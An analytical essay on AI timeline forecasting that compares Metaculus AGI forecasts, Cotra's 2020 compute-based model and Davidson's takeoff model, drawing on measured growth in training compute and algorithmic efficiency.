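Metaculus had also run something close to the forecast of a forecast that Yudkowsky wanted. When the side question about the site's top forecasters closed in late April, its community forecast was three years later than the weak date, and the answer turned out to be earlier than both. The side question's participants had therefore expected a later date, if anything, and did not foresee the second fall. Some of their entries may have been months old, but this is the only direct test of whether anyone foresaw it.

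Gato was also real news for the weak question, which required a single system, as the forecaster who moved from 2034 to 2026 explained. Daniel Kokotajlo, however, thought Yudkowsky was being rude and obnoxious but was right that Metaculus should have moved before Gato, which only combined components that researchers had published over the previous few years. Kokotajlo considered his own AGI forecasts better than the typical one on Metaculus, but he thought it reasonable for outsiders to trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky, since neither had much of a track record.

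Both views of Gato can be right about the weak question, because the components were public but nobody outside DeepMind could know that it was about to combine them. Kokotajlo's criticism applies better to the strong question, where Gato gave forecasters much less reason to move the date.

Yudkowsky made one forecast that others could score, a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano gave 8%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two, which is weak evidence. Christiano had said beforehand that he expected the result to be mostly noise.

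### What the 2020 model got wrong

Whether Cotra should have shortened her timelines earlier depends on which of her inputs were wrong and whether anyone could have known. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 review compares the growth rates she assumed in her model with those Epoch AI measured for 2020 to 2025. The first assumed figure below follows from the other two.

| What grows | Assumed growth per year | Measured growth per year |
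|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective computation (the two multiplied) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. Part of the rest comes from longer training runs, which the model did not include. Over five years, the difference between annual growth factors of 3.6 and 10.7 compounds to a factor of about 230.

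Alexander traces the error to Cotra's main source, which measured progress on an image-recognition task that was already easy. Later research found that the rate of progress can differ by a factor of ten between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple improvements. Cotra had warned in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

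Some readers noticed the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned almost in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, but he mainly criticised the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had two more years of data and argued that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values rather than distributions for algorithmic progress and chip prices.

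As Kokotajlo remembers it, he went through Cotra's spreadsheet soon after her 2020 report came out, changed each parameter to what he thought was more accurate, and got a median of about 2030 for transformative AI. He thought it needed much less computation than she estimated, and worried that the requirement would fall faster than she projected. Yudkowsky objected that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people are choosing parameters to suit their intuitions. Kokotajlo replied that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions. Either way, a reader of the report could reach 2030 without the 2022 results.

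### Davidson's model with measured trends

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which adds the automation of AI research to Cotra's method, is the closest thing to a second edition of hers. It works in three steps:

- **The requirement.** Davidson's central estimate for AI that can do every task in the economy was 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP.
- **The gap.** AI that can do 20% of tasks needs 10,000 times less effective computation than AI that can do all of them, and AI that can do 1% needs 100 times less again.
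- **The feedback.** As AI takes over research tasks and investors respond to its success, chips and algorithms improve faster. Each doubling of the effort put into software research yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

In Open Philanthropy's summary, the median time for AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% is three years. At a constant growth rate of 3.6 times a year, the same progress would take about seven years. The 2030 date that Astral Codex Ten reports comes from John Crox's 2025 report card, which puts Epoch AI's measurements into this model.

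*Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a detailed 2025 re-run of the same model, also ends up at about 2030, but the growth rates explain only part of the change. (It puts growth in the original model at 2.5 times a year and measured growth at about 12, so its figures differ somewhat from Alexander's.)

| Inputs changed | AI can do every task in the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth in computation and algorithms | Late 2034 |
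| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The average over a range of scenarios is 2030. The lower requirement is 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson's. It comes from an estimate that the AI systems of late 2024, at about 10<sup>27</sup> effective FLOP, could already do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. The distance from 2.5% to 100% is based on Davidson's gap. By the re-run's own account, the 2.5% is hard to establish from evidence, and its other scenarios use 1% and 10%.

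Alexander wrote that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. In the re-run, correcting both algorithmic progress and computation gives a date in late 2034, and reaching 2030 also takes a much lower requirement. Nobody could have derived the new requirement by the same method in 2020, because no AI system yet did a measurable share of AI research, and Kokotajlo's lower requirement was a judgement.

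### Two objections from 2026

The requirement also drew an objection from David Schneider-Joseph, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra's allowance for machines being less efficient than the brain, about 2.5 orders of magnitude, came partly from comparing things like dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with machine learning in 2020. Somebody using them in 2000 or 2040 would get nearly the same number, yet the model treats it as the requirement with 2020 algorithms and lowers it from there.

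This matters more if algorithms improve quickly. Cotra had relied on her wide distribution of requirements to cover ten years of progress in either direction. Ten years of progress is a factor of 14 if algorithms become 30% more efficient each year, but 59,000, or nearly five orders of magnitude, if they triple in efficiency each year. Correcting the growth rate therefore makes the starting point less reliable too, and a forecast of 2030 from the corrected model is less secure than it looks.

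The other objection came from Yudkowsky, who had predicted in 2021 that new methods would make Cotra's calculation obsolete. Alexander's review found that no such break had occurred. The nearest candidate was the reasoning models of 2024, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, but Alexander thought the change was too small to matter on Cotra's scale. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant exactly this kind of change, since a modest improvement within deep learning was enough to upset the calculation. One critic of the review added that GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. A more sympathetic reader answered that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

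Yudkowsky's 2021 essay says that an improvement within deep learning could be enough, which supports his reading. But he left reasoning models out of the essay, partly to avoid drawing attention to the idea, which he had discussed privately with Christiano in the 2010s. As a result, outsiders again have no specific forecast to check.

### How fast algorithms improve

Alexander's account depends on algorithms having improved threefold each year, and researchers disagree about that figure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures software progress by how much training computation a new method saves.

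But some methods, like the Chinchilla correction, save more compute in larger training runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, gives the example of the Transformer, the network design that replaced an older type in language models around 2018. Suppose the Transformer was N times as efficient as its predecessor at the scale of 2018 and is 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Someone who only trained larger models with the same algorithm would then appear to have made tenfold algorithmic progress. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study behind the threefold figure, has largely accepted this point about the study's method.

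This is a reason to use a lower rate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's model. She estimated the compute required with the methods of 2020, when leading language models already used the Transformer, so its growing advantage should not count again as later progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018. That is about 30% a year, the rate Alexander criticized Cotra for using.

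Better training data also reduces the FLOP a model needs, however. A small program called nanochat matches GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, about 600 times less than GPT-2 did. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, more efficient use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of FLOP, by a factor of 40 in seven years, or 1.7 times a year. (The split is a rough guess by a writer who admits to having no experience of training language models.)

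Other estimates are higher. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, though some of his examples may also count as hardware progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the training that follows text prediction. It finds that the computation needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter objected that most of this result comes from two or three wasteful models, whose developers had used enormous amounts of computation to make up for poor methods, so later models could match them with far less.

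The worked example for the 2020 model shows how much the disagreement matters. The table uses the model's medium-horizon requirement, removes Cotra's limit on the total saving, and keeps her other assumptions.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Basis | Year affordable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | The 2020 assumption, as Astral Codex Ten gives it | 2044 |
| 1.7 times | Algorithms and data in the nanochat comparison | 2038 |
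| 3 times | Epoch AI | 2032 |
| 3 times until 2023, then 16 times | Low end of MIRI's range | 2028 |

MIRI's rate is the least suitable for this purpose, because catching up with an inefficient model is easier than reaching a new level of capability. Choosing between 1.7 and 3 is harder, and the choice moves the date by six years. Even 1.7 puts the date six years earlier than Cotra's 1.3 does, so her assumption was too slow by any of these measurements that includes data.

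### Whether anyone moved for this reason in 2022

The Metaculus forecasters hardly mentioned algorithmic progress, the input that did most to make the 2020 model's forecast too late. Most of the comments Alexander collected in April were about PaLM. One was about Google's money, but Cotra had forecast spending fairly well. PaLM was also poor evidence of better algorithms, since Google had trained it without the Chinchilla correction.

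Chinchilla was the only result that spring directly about efficiency. Its 3.7-fold gain equals about 14 months of progress if efficiency triples each year, or five years at Cotra's rate. Forecasters who accepted her rate had reason to bring their dates forward as soon as the paper came out, but the weak AGI date apparently did not move much until the alarm of early April. A few people may have had efficiency in mind without writing about it.

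Cotra came closer in August, but her fourth reason included no new rate of algorithmic progress, and she counted Chinchilla as a reason for later dates. The commenter who suggested a halving time of about a year had given her the figure she needed. With that rate and no limit on the total saving, the worked example's date moves from 2043 to 2036. This correction alone would have justified most of the ten-year shift in her median, which she made almost entirely for other reasons.
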